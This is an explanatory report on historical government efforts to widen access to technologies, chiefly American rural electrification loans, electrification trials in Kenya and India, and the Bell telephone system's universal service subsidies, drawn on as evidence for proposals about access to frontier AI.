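# Historical attempts to mandate broad access to powerful technologies, and what they mean for frontier AI

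## What does it mean to mandate broad access to a technology?

An access mandate is any law, court order, public programme or official pressure meant to let many more people or firms use a technology. Governments have tried such mandates for electricity, the telephone, the transistor, radio and nuclear power, usually when some people had easy access and others had almost none. Their methods have ranged from cheap loans for farmers' cooperatives to a court order splitting up a telephone company. Some lawyers and economists now propose several of the same methods for artificial intelligence (AI), and these earlier cases are the main evidence on whether they work.

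### Technologies that whole economies use

Most of the technologies in this history are general-purpose technologies. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in the 1990s, and *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) reduces their definition to three criteria: the technology spreads to most sectors; it keeps improving, so its users' costs keep falling; and it makes it easier to invent and produce new things.

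Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Jovanovic and Rousseau estimate that it supplied about one percent of the horsepower in the median American manufacturing industry in 1894, and that adoption levelled off only around 1929. Computers spread less evenly across industries, but their price fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had. Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies meet each criterion to some extent, so the label marks a difference of degree. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, describe rival lists of four and six characteristics. They reject one characteristic, the absence of substitutes, because gas competed hard with electricity for household customers in the 1930s.

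AI meets all three of the usual criteria, according to *AI and the Economy* (2026). *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports that electricity took fourteen years to get from breakthrough to first usable product, while computing and AI took six each. The gains can take much longer to arrive. Jovanovic and Rousseau report that American productivity growth fell as electrification began in the 1890s and picked up only after 1915. A study that follows an access programme for two or three years may therefore miss most of its effects.

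Governments treat some of these technologies as strategic, a word that officials often leave vague. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2020) offer a rough formula for how strategic an asset is, which multiplies its importance by its externality and by the degree to which nations are rivals for the effect. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. Because the factors multiply, a low score on any one of them keeps the total low. Basic medical research is very important and benefits people far beyond the laboratory, but those benefits cross borders easily, so it scores low on rivalry.

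Ding and Dafoe rate American railways between 1850 and 1890 as highly strategic, along with electricity between 1890 and 1920. Railways let workers move, factories grow and food travel, but the railway companies could not collect most of that value, so left to themselves they would have built too little. Nitrates were strategic in the First World War for a different reason. Germany needed them for explosives, Chile was the main supplier, and the British navy could cut Germany off. So a government that calls a technology strategic may want to spread it widely at home while keeping it from rivals.

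### Why private supply leaves people out

To bring electricity to a village, a company must first put up poles and wires, which cost the same whether five households sign up or a hundred. A $10,000 line costs $2,000 per household if five sign up and $100 if a hundred do. Once the line is built, connecting another household takes little more than a cable to the house. The average cost keeps falling as customers join, so one company can serve the village more cheaply than two companies that each build their own line. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly.

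*Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2019) explains why a utility loses money when it charges the efficient price for a connection. That price is the cost of adding the last household that wants one, which is below the average cost, so someone has to cover the difference. Kenya's national utility, Kenya Power, estimated in the early 2010s that a rural connection cost it $1,435, but the fixed price was $398. When the government refused to let it charge $796, the utility announced that it would stop making most rural connections.

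A subsidy is not always worth paying, though. If homes are few and poor, the total value they place on power may be less than the cost of supplying it, whatever price they are charged. The case for a mandate then depends on value that household demand does not reflect. Neighbours may come round to charge their phones, children may study longer and earn more as adults, and some families may badly want a connection but be unable to borrow for it.

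Patents can also exclude people. A patent gives its owner the sole right to an invention for a limited term, and the owner can refuse to license it or set a fee that small firms cannot afford. Letting one more firm use an idea costs almost nothing, so any fee shuts out some users who could have benefited, but the fees also fund invention. When several companies hold patents on parts of the same machine, each can block the others from making it.

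A bottleneck is something one firm controls that rivals or users need and cannot reasonably duplicate. Lawyers call it an essential facility. Suppose a telephone company owns the wires into every home and also sells long-distance calls. A rival long-distance company cannot reach customers without those wires, and the owner gains by refusing access. Pitofsky, Patterson and Hooks (2002) write in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine Under U.S. Antitrust Law* that a firm that denies access to a truly essential facility is immune from most competition, at least for some time.

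American courts have given excluded rivals uneven help. When the long-distance company MCI sued AT&T, a federal appeals court required a claimant to show that a monopolist controls the facility, that the competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist has denied its use, and that sharing it is feasible. Nachbar (2023), in *Essential Facilities and the Law of the Hammer*, notes that the Supreme Court has addressed the essential facilities doctrine by name only once, when it refused to recognise it.

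Common carriage, a duty to serve all comers on reasonable terms without unjust discrimination, is much older than that doctrine. It applied to railways and telegraph companies. Utility law more broadly once covered wharves, grain elevators and slaughterhouses too, according to *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026). Sitaraman, a law professor, finds that these businesses resembled one another but did not all meet a single set of criteria. Most supplied something that many other activities depended on, in markets where competition worked badly.

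### The tools

| Tool | How it widens access | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Public credit | The state lends cheaply to people who will build where private lenders see too little return | Federal loans for power lines to American farms, from the 1930s |
| Universal service | Regulators keep a basic service affordable everywhere, usually through a cross-subsidy: some users pay above cost so that others can pay below it | The American telephone network |
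| Compulsory licensing | The state forces a patent owner to let others use the invention, free or for a set fee | The 1956 settlement that opened Bell's patents |
| Breakup | A court splits a firm, so that the owner of the bottleneck no longer competes with the companies that need it | The Bell telephone monopoly, 1984 |
| Sharing rules | A regulator makes a network owner rent parts of the network to rivals at set prices (unbundling) | American local telephone networks after 1996 |
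| Patent pools | Several patent owners license their patents together, so that a user needs one agreement | American aircraft makers, 1917, under government pressure |
| Allocation of a public resource | The state decides who may use something it controls, and by what rule | The radio spectrum |
| Direct public supply | The state provides the technology itself | American research reactors and nuclear fuel for other countries, from the 1950s |

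Each tool addresses a particular obstacle. A compulsory licence can help an inventor blocked by a patent, where a cheap loan would be little use, but it does nothing for a farm ten miles from the nearest power line. Much of the argument over AI is about which obstacle, if any, limits access.

Mandating broad access to AI may mean different things in different parts of the industry. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023), a university policy centre, describes generative AI as four layers: chips, cloud, models and applications. The chips are specialised processors, which cloud companies install by the thousand in data centres and rent out. Developers use this computing power to train models, which produce text, images or code, and the same or other firms use the models to build applications such as chatbots. "Compute" usually means the chips and data centres together. A frontier model is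 one of the most capable models at a given time. Its developer usually keeps its parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, private and sells use of the model over the internet. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Power is most visibly concentrated in the cloud layer. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ali, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the cloud market and were expanding into the layers around it. This concentration is one reason for proposals to regulate parts of AI as a utility.

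### Access, adoption and benefit

Access means being able to get a technology on stated terms, adoption means taking it up, and benefit means being measurably better off for it. One does not necessarily lead to the others, though people often talk as if it does. The best demonstration of this is an experiment that Lee and colleagues ran in western Kenya between 2013 and 2017.

Researchers in Kenya chose 150 rural communities that already had an electric transformer, and 2,289 households there without power. A connection usually cost $398, in a region where most households earned less than $1,000 a year. In half of the communities, the researchers offered a lower price of $284, $171 or $0, chosen by lot. The other half kept the usual price. *The Impact of Subsidies on the Demand for Electrification in Rural Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, reports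 that 1 percent of households connected at the full price. The share was about 5 percentage points higher at $284 and about 21 points higher at $171, and almost everyone connected when it was free.

Almost no households connected on the official terms, and nearly all did when the connection was fully subsidized. But the newly connected households used very little electricity, and surveys about 16 and 32 months after connection found no meaningful change in what families owned or spent, in their health, or in their children's test scores. Households were willing to pay roughly a fifth of what the connections cost to build.

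Lee and colleagues note several caveats. Families had only eight weeks to find the money, so low demand may partly reflect a shortage of cash. The grid was unreliable, and some of the construction cost came from inflated bills and charges for missing poles. The 32-month follow-up is short compared with the decades that factories took to reorganise around electric motors. The result is about poor households among the last to be connected, and studies of electrification elsewhere have reached conflicting conclusions.

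### Telling a policy's effect from everything else

A lottery of that kind is rare. Most access mandates took effect across a whole industry or country, so historians have to work out what would have happened without them.

The tempting shortcut is to compare before with after. Suppose that a programme reaches one group of counties, and the number of farms with electricity there rises from 10 in every hundred to 20. The programme looks to be worth 10 farms per hundred. But power was spreading anyway. In similar counties that the programme never reached, the number went from 10 to 14 over the same years. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

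(20 − 10) − (14 − 10) = 6

The estimated effect is 6, and the before-and-after figure overstated it by two-thirds.

Comparing people who joined a programme with people who did not is no more reliable, because the two groups differ from the start. The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation in Practice*, a handbook for officials, uses invented data on a health insurance subsidy to show how much the choice of method can matter. Spending on care fell from $14.40 to $7.80 among households that enrolled and rose from $20.60 to $21.80 among those that did not. A before-and-after comparison puts the saving at $6.60, a comparison of the two groups afterwards puts it at about $14, and difference-in-differences puts it at $7.80. The government in the example will extend the scheme only if it saves at least $9, so it would do so only if it relied on the comparison of the two groups afterwards.

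The method assumes that, without the policy, both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Nobody can observe this directly. If the counties that got power loans also got a new seaport, the estimate combines the effects of both. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in the years before the policy. They can also run the same calculation on a group the policy could not have affected, where the estimate should be zero. Passing these checks makes the assumption more believable but does not prove it.

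Estimates can also mislead when a policy reaches different places in different years. The regression economists long used for such cases can give some effects negative weight, so in principle it can show harm even if every place gained. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, reran 1,430 of these estimates from 116 economics papers with newer methods that avoid the problem. The sign changed in 12 to 15 percent of comparisons, often because of statistical noise, and Hull estimates a 0.7 to 2.4 percent chance of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign. This is fairly reassuring about older studies, but they could still be wrong if the groups they compared were already on different trends, which Hull did not test.

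Comparison groups are hard to find for general-purpose technologies because these technologies eventually reach nearly everyone, and their effects spill over to people who never adopted them. Cave and colleagues looked at five such technologies and found that a suitable base case was often missing.

Most of the strong studies of access mandates concern the United States, so they cover only the tools of one country's courts and agencies. Most also measure patents or farm output. Economists often gauge follow-on invention by counting the later patents that cite an earlier one, and farm output is a reasonable gauge of benefit to farmers, but neither measure shows how widely access spread. A jump in patents citing Bell's inventions could come from a few dozen companies or from thousands.

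## Did cheap public loans bring electricity to farms?

In 1930, about one American farm in ten had electricity, compared with 85 percent of other homes. The main reason was the distance between customers. A General Electric magazine estimated in 1925 that a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in the country. At $2,000 a mile, a rough figure for a rural line at the time, that came to $10 to $40 per customer in a city and nearly $700 per farm.

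Power companies had tested the rural market and found it unprofitable. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) reports that in 1923 the companies' trade association supervised the building of lines to 359 farm families and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000. State regulators often set a single statewide ceiling on electricity prices, which made it hard to charge farmers more for their longer lines.

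President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935 to lend money for rural power lines. By 1950 more than 90 percent of farms had electricity. The loans explain only some of that rise, and whether farmers ended up better off is a separate question.

### How the lending worked

The REA made 25-year loans at between 2.69 and 3 percent, roughly the rate the federal government paid on its long-term bonds. Most loans of this type cost 6 percent, according to *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback 2013), an economic study of the programme's first years. The REA also made five-year loans for wiring houses, and it later lent for rural telephones.

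Private power companies had experience running power lines and could apply for the cheap loans, but many didn't. The REA insisted on low prices for farmers, and the companies expected to lose money at those prices. So about 90 percent of the money went to cooperatives, most of them new, which were nonprofit companies owned by their customers.

The REA was lending to organisations that barely existed, so it had to do a lot of work that banks usually don't. Many farmers distrusted cooperatives because dairy cooperatives and others had failed in the 1920s. REA officers went to farm meetings, explained what electricity could do, and told farmers to start by marking on a county map where the line should go. Power companies sent people to the same meetings to ask loaded questions about what members would owe if the loan wasn't repaid. A member risked only a $5 joining fee, but the scare delayed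 some cooperatives and stopped others from forming.

The law was another obstacle. In many states it was unclear how to incorporate or tax an electric cooperative, or whether the state utility commission had authority over it. The REA wrote a model bill that exempted cooperatives from state regulation on the grounds that they regulated themselves, and 23 states had passed it by 1940. Cooperatives also needed permission to run lines over private land, and often had no power to compel the owner. The REA's standard procedure was to put members from each locality on the board, since they could track down absentee landowners.

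Most cooperatives bought their electricity from existing suppliers, and these purchases made up about three-quarters of their spending. The REA therefore rejected applications if the wholesale price was too high for the project to cover its costs. It also drafted standard contracts without clauses that were dangerous to a small buyer. If no supplier would sell for about one cent per kilowatt-hour, the REA could lend the cooperative money to build its own diesel generator. Less than 4 percent of the lending went to such plants, but the option of building one must have helped in bargaining with suppliers.

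The REA also approved each cooperative's managers and accountants and ran training courses for them. Because the cooperatives used standard bookkeeping, the REA could see early which loans were in trouble.

The REA's engineers also redesigned the power lines. They doubled the distance between poles and removed bulky hardware, and crews built the lines in assembly-line fashion, which cut construction time by more than 60 percent. The cost fell from $2,000 a mile to $850. Those are the REA's own figures, but Lewis and Severnini, using a different account and 1990 prices, also report a drop of about half, from at least $13,500 a mile in the early 1930s to under $7,200.

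By 1940, REA loans had paid for more than 250,000 miles of line to over 956,000 farms, more than doubling the number of farms with electricity. Because the REA wanted its loans repaid, it favoured projects near the existing grid, where power cost less to deliver, rather than starting with the worst-off farms. This preference is only weakly visible in the lending records, where distance to the nearest generating station and transmission line explains about 3 percent of the variation in loans per farm between counties.

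### What the loans were worth

Kitchens and Fishback describe a typical project as a $230,000 loan to build 250 miles of line for about 800 customers, or 3.2 customers a mile. That was about the density that had deterred private companies. About three-quarters of the customers were farms, and the rest were schools, churches, stores and small shops.

If a borrower repays a loan L in equal yearly payments over 25 years at interest rate r, each payment is

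L × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−25)

At 3 percent the cooperative paid about $13,200 a year, or $16.50 per customer. At 6 percent it would have paid about $18,000, or $22.50 per customer. So the cheap loan saved each customer about $6 a year.

A private lender who wanted 6 percent would have given about $169,000 in exchange for the 25 payments of $13,200. The REA gave $230,000, so the subsidy was worth about $61,000, or nearly 27 percent of the loan. Kitchens and Fishback put the subsidy at 18 to 26 percent. Their low figure assumes that cooperatives could have borrowed at 5 percent, the average rate on farm mortgages, and their high figure matches a 6 percent loan with monthly payments.

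The cheaper line saved more money than the cheaper loan did. The table uses the same formula for the old and new costs of a line, with 3.2 customers per mile.

| Cost of line | Yearly payment per customer at 6 percent | Yearly payment per customer at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 a mile | $49 | $36 |
| $850 a mile | $21 | $15 |

A cooperative that borrowed at the private rate to build the new kind of line would have paid much less than one that borrowed at the REA's rate to build the old kind. Some of the fall in cost might have happened without the REA, since other builders could have come up with the same designs. Still, the cheaper line designs were probably the most valuable part of the programme, and describing it as "cheap loans" leaves them out.

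Borrowers saved an amount equal to 27 percent of the loans, but the program cost taxpayers much less. The government lent at about the rate it borrowed at, so as long as cooperatives repaid, its main expense was the engineers, advisers and trainers. Nearly all of them did repay. At the end of 1942, 0.7 percent of borrowers were behind on principal and more than half were ahead of schedule. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation, which refinanced house mortgages in the same decade, foreclosed on 20 percent of its loans.

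Taxpayers carried the risk that farm incomes would collapse again, a risk private lenders would have charged for. The loans' record was also good partly because the REA rejected weak projects.

### What farms gained in the first years

By 1938 the REA had counted over 200 uses for electricity on a farm, from heated chicken coops to lights that stopped sows from trampling their young. It claimed that saving a single piglet paid for a year's electricity. But the agency was promoting its own programme, and these examples do not show what happened on the average farm.

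Kitchens and Fishback compared 1,377 mostly rural counties, some of which got REA loans between 1935 and 1939, to see whether those that received more lending per farm did better over the 1930s. They allowed for distance from the grid, conditions in the county before the programme, and money from other New Deal schemes, which were spending heavily in the same places.

The average loan in counties that got any was $77 per farm, in 1967 dollars. Kitchens and Fishback estimate that a loan of that size raised the value of output per farm by about 5 percent, crop value per acre by about 6 percent, and the price of farmland and buildings by nearly 5 percent. The $77 is an average over all the county's farms, including those with no line, so the effect on a farm that got power was probably larger, unless farms without power gained too. Farmers also spent about 3 percent fewer days working away from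 the farm. There is weaker evidence that fewer infants died.

These gains mostly slowed a decline. Output per farm in the counties with loans fell by about 5 percent between 1929 and 1939, and without the loans it would have fallen by about 10 percent. The rest of the local economy changed little. Shops sold slightly more, but their workers did not earn more, and factory wages did not clearly change.

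Kitchens and Fishback also tested whether the later loans were linked to growth in the 1920s, before the REA existed. They found no link after allowing for starting conditions.

That is reassuring, but it does not rule out a difference that first appeared in the 1930s. The counties without loans had farms about four times as large on average, which suggests that many of them lay in the dry plains, where the droughts of that decade did the most damage. Drought may therefore explain some of the apparent benefit of the loans.

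### What happened over seventy years

Lewis and Severnini studied a longer period and used a different source of variation, the opening of more than 600 large power plants in the United States between 1930 and 1960. Owners chose sites for their access to coal, cooling water or a suitable river, and to supply cities. Rural customers could have used less than 10 percent of the output. Whether a plant opened near a given farm was therefore largely a matter of chance, and a nearby plant made it easier for the farm to get connected.

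Lewis and Severnini followed 2,162 rural counties and compared those that gained a much closer power plant with others in the same state that did not. In the short run, electricity slowed migration out of rural areas and raised the prices of farms and houses. It did not raise local incomes, and manufacturing jobs fell by about as much as farm jobs rose.

The extra amount people pay to live and farm in a place with electricity indicates how much they value having it. Lewis and Severnini use this reasoning to estimate that a typical farm household would have given up 24 percent of its annual income for electricity. About 60 percent of the benefit came from a better home and the rest from more productive farming. The gain easily justified the cost of the lines, even with fewer than four farms to the mile.

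The 24 percent figure rests on a long extrapolation, however. Having a plant ten miles closer raised the share of farms with electricity by only about a third of a percentage point, and raised farmland values by about 0.45 percent. Lewis and Severnini divide the second number by the first to estimate the effect of taking a county from no electric farms to all of them. If a nearby plant raised land prices in any other way, even slightly, the estimate would be much too high. Their draft from ten months earlier put the figure at 41 percent. It seems safe to say that farm families valued electricity a great deal, but exactly how much is less certain.

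The long-run results come from comparing counties that gained a nearby power plant mostly in the 1930s with counties that gained one between 1940 and 1960. The two groups had followed similar paths before 1930, and by 1960 nearly every farm in both had electricity, yet they kept diverging. By 2000 the early counties had 15 percent more people and 18 percent more jobs than the later ones, and by 1990 their houses and land were worth 10 to 12 percent more.

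Near cities, the early counties turned into suburbs and lost farmland. In remote areas, farming stayed stronger, and farm revenue per worker was 15 percent higher in 2000.

Getting electricity a decade or two earlier seems to have had effects that lasted half a century, but part of this may be growth that shifted between counties, with no gain for the country as a whole. A family that moved to a suburb in an early county might otherwise have moved to one in a late county. The study also covers electricity from every source, including private companies and federal dams, so it is better evidence about the effects of rural electricity than about the REA's loans in particular.

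### Would farmers have got power anyway?

The best argument that farms would have got electricity without public loans is that private lines were already spreading. The share of farms with electricity rose from about 3 percent in 1925 to 10 percent in 1930. If it had kept growing at roughly that pace, most farms would have had power by the 1950s. Farmers who could not wait for a line could buy a generator.

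Generators were not a serious alternative for most farms, and fewer than 4 percent had one in 1930. Lewis and Severnini report that a small one-kilowatt diesel set cost between $2,300 and $5,200, and typically more than $500 a year to run. A mile of REA line cost under $7,200, so with four farms to the mile each farm's share was about $1,800, and the line could run far more equipment.

The argument that private companies would have electrified farms without the REA is harder to settle. They kept building in the countryside after 1935, so the REA cannot account for the whole rise from 10 to 90 percent of farms. But the growth of the late 1920s started from almost nothing, and the companies presumably connected the easiest farms first. The Depression then reduced both farm incomes and willingness to invest. The strongest evidence against the argument is that the companies mostly turned down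 loans at 3 percent. By 1940, the cooperatives had more miles of distribution line than the country's five largest private utilities.

If farmers valued electricity as highly as Lewis and Severnini think, it is unclear why companies didn't connect more of them. A farm that would pay $2,400 a year for service that cost $1,800 to install should have been an attractive customer. Perhaps the price ceilings stopped companies from charging what power was worth to farmers, or farmers lacked the cash during the Depression, or companies underestimated how much electricity farmers would use.

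There is some evidence that they were wrong. In the Red Wing project, a 1920s trial in Minnesota, eight farms got a power line and free use of electrical equipment, and used 50 percent more electricity than the organisers had predicted.

The REA probably brought power to many farms years earlier than they would otherwise have had it, but nobody has a good estimate of how many years. Kitchens and Fishback's loan data stop in 1939, and Lewis and Severnini do not separate public lines from private ones.

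### Kenya and India

Modern programmes have often connected people without improving their lives much in the years that followed. In the clearest case, a Kenyan experiment by Lee and colleagues, even free connections brought little measurable gain.

Even a well-run programme might barely have paid off. At full coverage, a connection cost about $739 per household, against an estimated value to the household of $147. Lee and colleagues also estimated the gain in a best case where incomes grow steadily for 30 years, families can borrow freely, and there are no blackouts, delays or overbilling. It was $83 per household by one method and $166 by another.

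India's government launched a much bigger programme in 2005, which reached over 400,000 villages. A population threshold decided which villages were eligible, so Burlig and Preonas (2024), in *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?*, could compare villages just above and just below it, which should otherwise have been similar. Satellite images of lights at night confirmed that eligible villages used more electricity, but the economic effects after three to five years were limited. Burlig and Preonas estimate that full electrification reduces welfare in small villages but has better results in large ones.

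### Why the American results look better

The results differ partly because researchers measured different things. The Kenyan and Indian studies looked for changes in outcomes such as work and schooling. In the United States, local incomes did not rise in the short run either. The gains appeared in land and house prices, which a study of farm wages alone might have missed. But measurement cannot explain the whole difference, because most of the Kenyan households would not or could not pay even $171 for a connection.

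Income strongly affects how much a connection is worth, because richer households use more power. American output per person in 1935 was about eight times that of Kenya or India when their programmes began, according to *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2019). In the Kenyan experiment, newly connected homes used about 11 kilowatt-hours a month, while the average home in Nairobi used 190. Lee and colleagues calculate that a connection used at about the lower level is worth at most $293 to the household over its lifetime, and one used at the higher level at least $1,857. The average connection in the experiment cost $1,226.

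American farmers also had help buying electrical equipment. A federal agency that Roosevelt's government set up in 1934 financed appliances with a typical deposit of 15 percent and about 30 months to repay. Another, the Federal Housing Administration, had insured about 1.45 million home improvement loans by 1937, many of them for equipment. By comparison, Kenyan households in the experiment got basic wiring, a light socket and two outlets.

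Lewis and Severnini suggest that a shortage of credit may explain the weaker results in poor countries. It probably explains some of them, but companies in Kenya were selling home solar systems on credit at the time, and only 14 percent of households in the comparison group owned one. Complementary investment matters for businesses too. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Robert Fetter and Faraz Usmani, who found that the Indian programme created more non-farm jobs in villages that also benefited from a boom in the price of guar, a local crop. A public programme that supplies AI computing power to people without the data or staff to use it could run into the same problem.

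Reliability was also poor. During 14 months of the Kenyan project, 29 of the 150 local transformers failed for long periods, four months on average. Households waited 188 days for power after their paperwork. A refrigerator or an electric mill is a bad purchase under those conditions. However, Lee and colleagues did not find that recent blackouts made households noticeably less willing to connect, so it is unclear how much of the gap poor reliability explains.

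The American evidence gives less support than it seems to for the most common defence of disappointing programmes, that the benefits of electricity take time. Counties that got electricity early did pull further ahead for decades, but farm output was already responding within five years of the first REA loans. *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, by Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues, tests the idea directly by following 41 communities for up to ten years after the grid arrived. Nearly half of the households still had no connection, and connected households used little electricity and did not use more over time. Ten years is short next to the American record, but there is no sign yet of a slow start turning into growth.

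Household studies may miss the gains from electrifying other places. VoxDev's *How communities benefit from rural electrification in Africa* (2025) argues that in much of Africa the biggest benefits may come from powering community services. Kenya's government had connected most rural schools, clinics and market centres before Lee and colleagues began their experiment, so it measured only the additional gains from wiring homes. The REA's loans, by contrast, connected farms, schools and shops together.

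Finally, the REA lent to groups that had organised themselves, signed up members, found a supplier and shown that they could repay, so the farms it reached were not a random sample. People who go to that trouble probably have plans for the electricity. The Kenyan data suggest the same, though the samples are small. Households willing to pay at least $171 went on to acquire more kinds of appliances and seemed to benefit more, while those that connected only when it was free showed almost no gain. The households willing to pay also tended to be richer and better educated to begin with. Lending to people who can repay helps an access programme get a high return, but it leaves the poorest and most remote households until last.

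## How did the telephone reach almost every home?

Many American farmers got telephones long before they got electricity, then gave them up. In 1920, about 39 percent of farms had a telephone, a higher share than among all households. By 1940, only 25 percent did.

Nearly every home had a telephone by the late 1970s, and people in the industry usually credit regulated monopoly. In their account, the government let the Bell system (the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, or AT&T, and its local companies) run most of the network, and in return Bell used long-distance revenue to keep local service cheap. The communications scholar Mueller (1997) disputes most of this in *Universal Service*, arguing that competition built the network and that the subsidy came after most households already had a telephone. The dates confirm the point about the subsidy, but the case for competition is less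 certain.

### Two telephones on one desk

Bell's basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Until then the Bell companies had sold mainly to businesses in cities. Mueller (1994), in *Universal Service in Telephone History*, counts about 252,000 telephones nationwide in 1895, 90 percent of them in businesses. Rural areas had 62 percent of the population and 3 percent of the telephones. Ninety-seven percent of incorporated places with fewer than 2,500 people had no exchange, the switchboard that connected a town's calls. High costs do not explain the lack of rural service well, because operators connected calls by hand and a small switchboard was simpler and cheaper to run than a big one.

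Thousands of independent companies then entered the business, often in towns that Bell had ignored. By 1907 they had opened about 10,000 public exchanges, and farmers and other rural groups had set up nearly 18,000 small systems. Bell responded by opening about 4,500 exchanges in places with fewer than 10,000 people. Average monthly rates for local service fell by more than half between 1894 and 1900.

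The rival systems did not connect, so a Bell customer could not call an independent's customer across the street. Larger businesses and government offices rented a telephone from each. In the first decade of the twentieth century, more than half the people in towns of over 5,000 lived where two unconnected exchanges competed.

Mueller thinks this inconvenience drove the expansion. A telephone is worth more to its owner when it reaches more people. If two networks connect, each company's customers benefit when the other company grows, but if they don't, a company keeps the whole advantage of each new customer, so wiring a small town may be worthwhile even at a loss. In 1909, one Bell manager admitted to building exchanges whose only justification was to make Bell's service more valuable than its rival's.

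### How the competition ended

Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, introduced the slogan "universal service" in 1907. He meant a single connected system under one company, not a telephone in every home. AT&T bought up independent telephone companies to build that system, and by 1913 it faced antitrust suits and calls for the government to take over long-distance lines.

AT&T answered with the Kingsbury Commitment, a letter that its vice-president Nathan Kingsbury sent to the Attorney General on December 19, 1913. AT&T promised to give up its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing independents, and open its long-distance lines to independents.

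The letter's terms were too poor to join up the rival networks, though people often credit it with doing so. An independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents a call on top of the normal charge. Only the independent's customers could place calls between the two networks. The offer covered only exchanges more than 50 miles apart, and 95 percent of calls covered shorter distances. Mueller found no sizeable independent that accepted the offer. AT&T had written the terms, and the Justice Department did nothing when independents complained about them.

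The promise to stop buying competitors mattered more, but it held for only a few years. The Justice Department let Bell and the independents swap territories, which gave each local monopolies, as long as Bell's share of the country's telephones did not grow. Much of the public supported mergers. In 1917, 63 percent of Kentucky's voters backed an amendment allowing telephone companies to merge, although the companies wanted to do so largely to raise their rates. Congress legalised such mergers nationally in the Willis-Graham Act of 1921.

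State regulators also kept new telephone companies out. In the Ohio village of New Washington, the state commission rejected a company's application to set up a system with lower rates than the existing one, even though the village government supported the application.

### Who had a telephone, and when

The household figures below come from *Selected Communications Media* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2003), and the farm figures from USDA's *Telephone-Farms Reporting, by Divisions and States*.

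| Year | Households with a telephone (%) | Farms with a telephone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 35.0 | 38.7 |
| 1930 | 40.9 | 34.0 |
| 1940 | 36.9 | 25.0 |
| 1950 | 61.8 | 38.2 |
| 1959 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| 1970 | 90.5 | |
| 1979 | 98.0 | |
| 1980 (new method) | 93.0 | |
| 2001 | 94.6 | |

The older household figures are probably a few points too high, because the series drops from 98 to 93 percent when the method changes. Mueller puts the 1920 figure at 30 percent.

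The number of farms with a telephone fell under the monopoly, from 2.5 million in 1920 to 1.5 million in 1940. The Depression does not explain all of the decline, which began in the 1920s, when the share of all households with a telephone was still rising. Farm prices had collapsed after the First World War, and cars gave farmers another way to reach their neighbours. Competition had also just ended, which fits Mueller's argument, but the census figures are not enough to separate these causes.

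Most households nevertheless got their first telephone under the monopoly. The share with a telephone rose from 37 percent in 1940 to about 90 percent in 1970. Mueller argues that this happened because Americans were getting richer and wanted telephones, just as they wanted televisions. Television spread even faster, from 9 percent of homes in 1950 to 87 percent in 1960, without a comparable subsidy. But a television needs no wire to the house, so the comparison does not show that telephone companies would have reached remote homes unaided. The companies were slow to reach poor homes. In 1960, about one household in five had no telephone available, compared with 55 percent in Mississippi, according to the Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables*.

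There is good evidence that early competition sped up the spread of telephones. By 1912 the United States had 8.8 telephones for every 100 people and Europe had 0.7. In Iowa, where independents ran 84 percent of the telephones in 1907, 86 percent of farms had one by 1920. But the United States was also richer than most of Europe, and equipment was getting cheaper. In Connecticut and Massachusetts, independents had only 2 or 3 percent of the telephones, yet about 52 percent of farms had service. In Mueller's own comparison of states, the average value of a farm explains 29 percent of the variation in farm telephones and the independents' share explains 13 percent. There is even less evidence that the rival networks' refusal to connect with each other mattered, as opposed to competition in general, because no similar country had rival networks that did connect.

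### Making long-distance callers pay for local lines

The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Its opening words include the aim of making service available, "so far as possible," to everyone in the country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), some courts have read this as making universal service a basic goal of telephone regulation. But Mueller found nothing in the records of the Act's passage about how many homes had telephones. Congress was mainly worried about AT&T's finances and wanted one regulator with the resources to oversee the company. In its first decade the FCC pushed long-distance prices down, which left less money for local service.

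The cross-subsidy grew out of an accounting problem. The wire from a house to the exchange carries both local and long-distance calls, and its cost doesn't depend on the number of calls. Regulators had to decide how much of that cost to assign to each service.

Suppose the wires to 100 homes cost $2,000 a month, and the households together make 2,000 minutes of long-distance calls. If local bills cover the whole cost, each home pays $20. If regulators shift $500 of that cost to long-distance calls, each local bill falls to $15 and each long-distance minute costs an extra 25 cents.

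| Long-distance minutes a month | Household's share of the wires, no subsidy | Household's share, with subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $15 |
| 20 | $20 | $20 |
| 60 | $20 | $30 |

The money goes from people who make many long-distance calls to people who make few, so a poor family with relatives in another state may subsidize a rich family that seldom calls anyone.

In 1950 interstate calls made up less than 3 percent of local line use, and regulators assigned about the same share of local line costs to long distance. Senator Ernest McFarland pressed the FCC to raise the share of costs, and it rose to 5 percent over the agency's objections. By 1965 it was 7 percent, while interstate calls made up 4 percent of use. A new formula in 1970 counted each interstate minute roughly three times, and between 1965 and 1982 regulators shifted a further 20 percent of local costs to long distance.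 The average monthly charge for a home telephone, in 1980 dollars, fell from $14.70 in 1965 to $8.60 in 1980.

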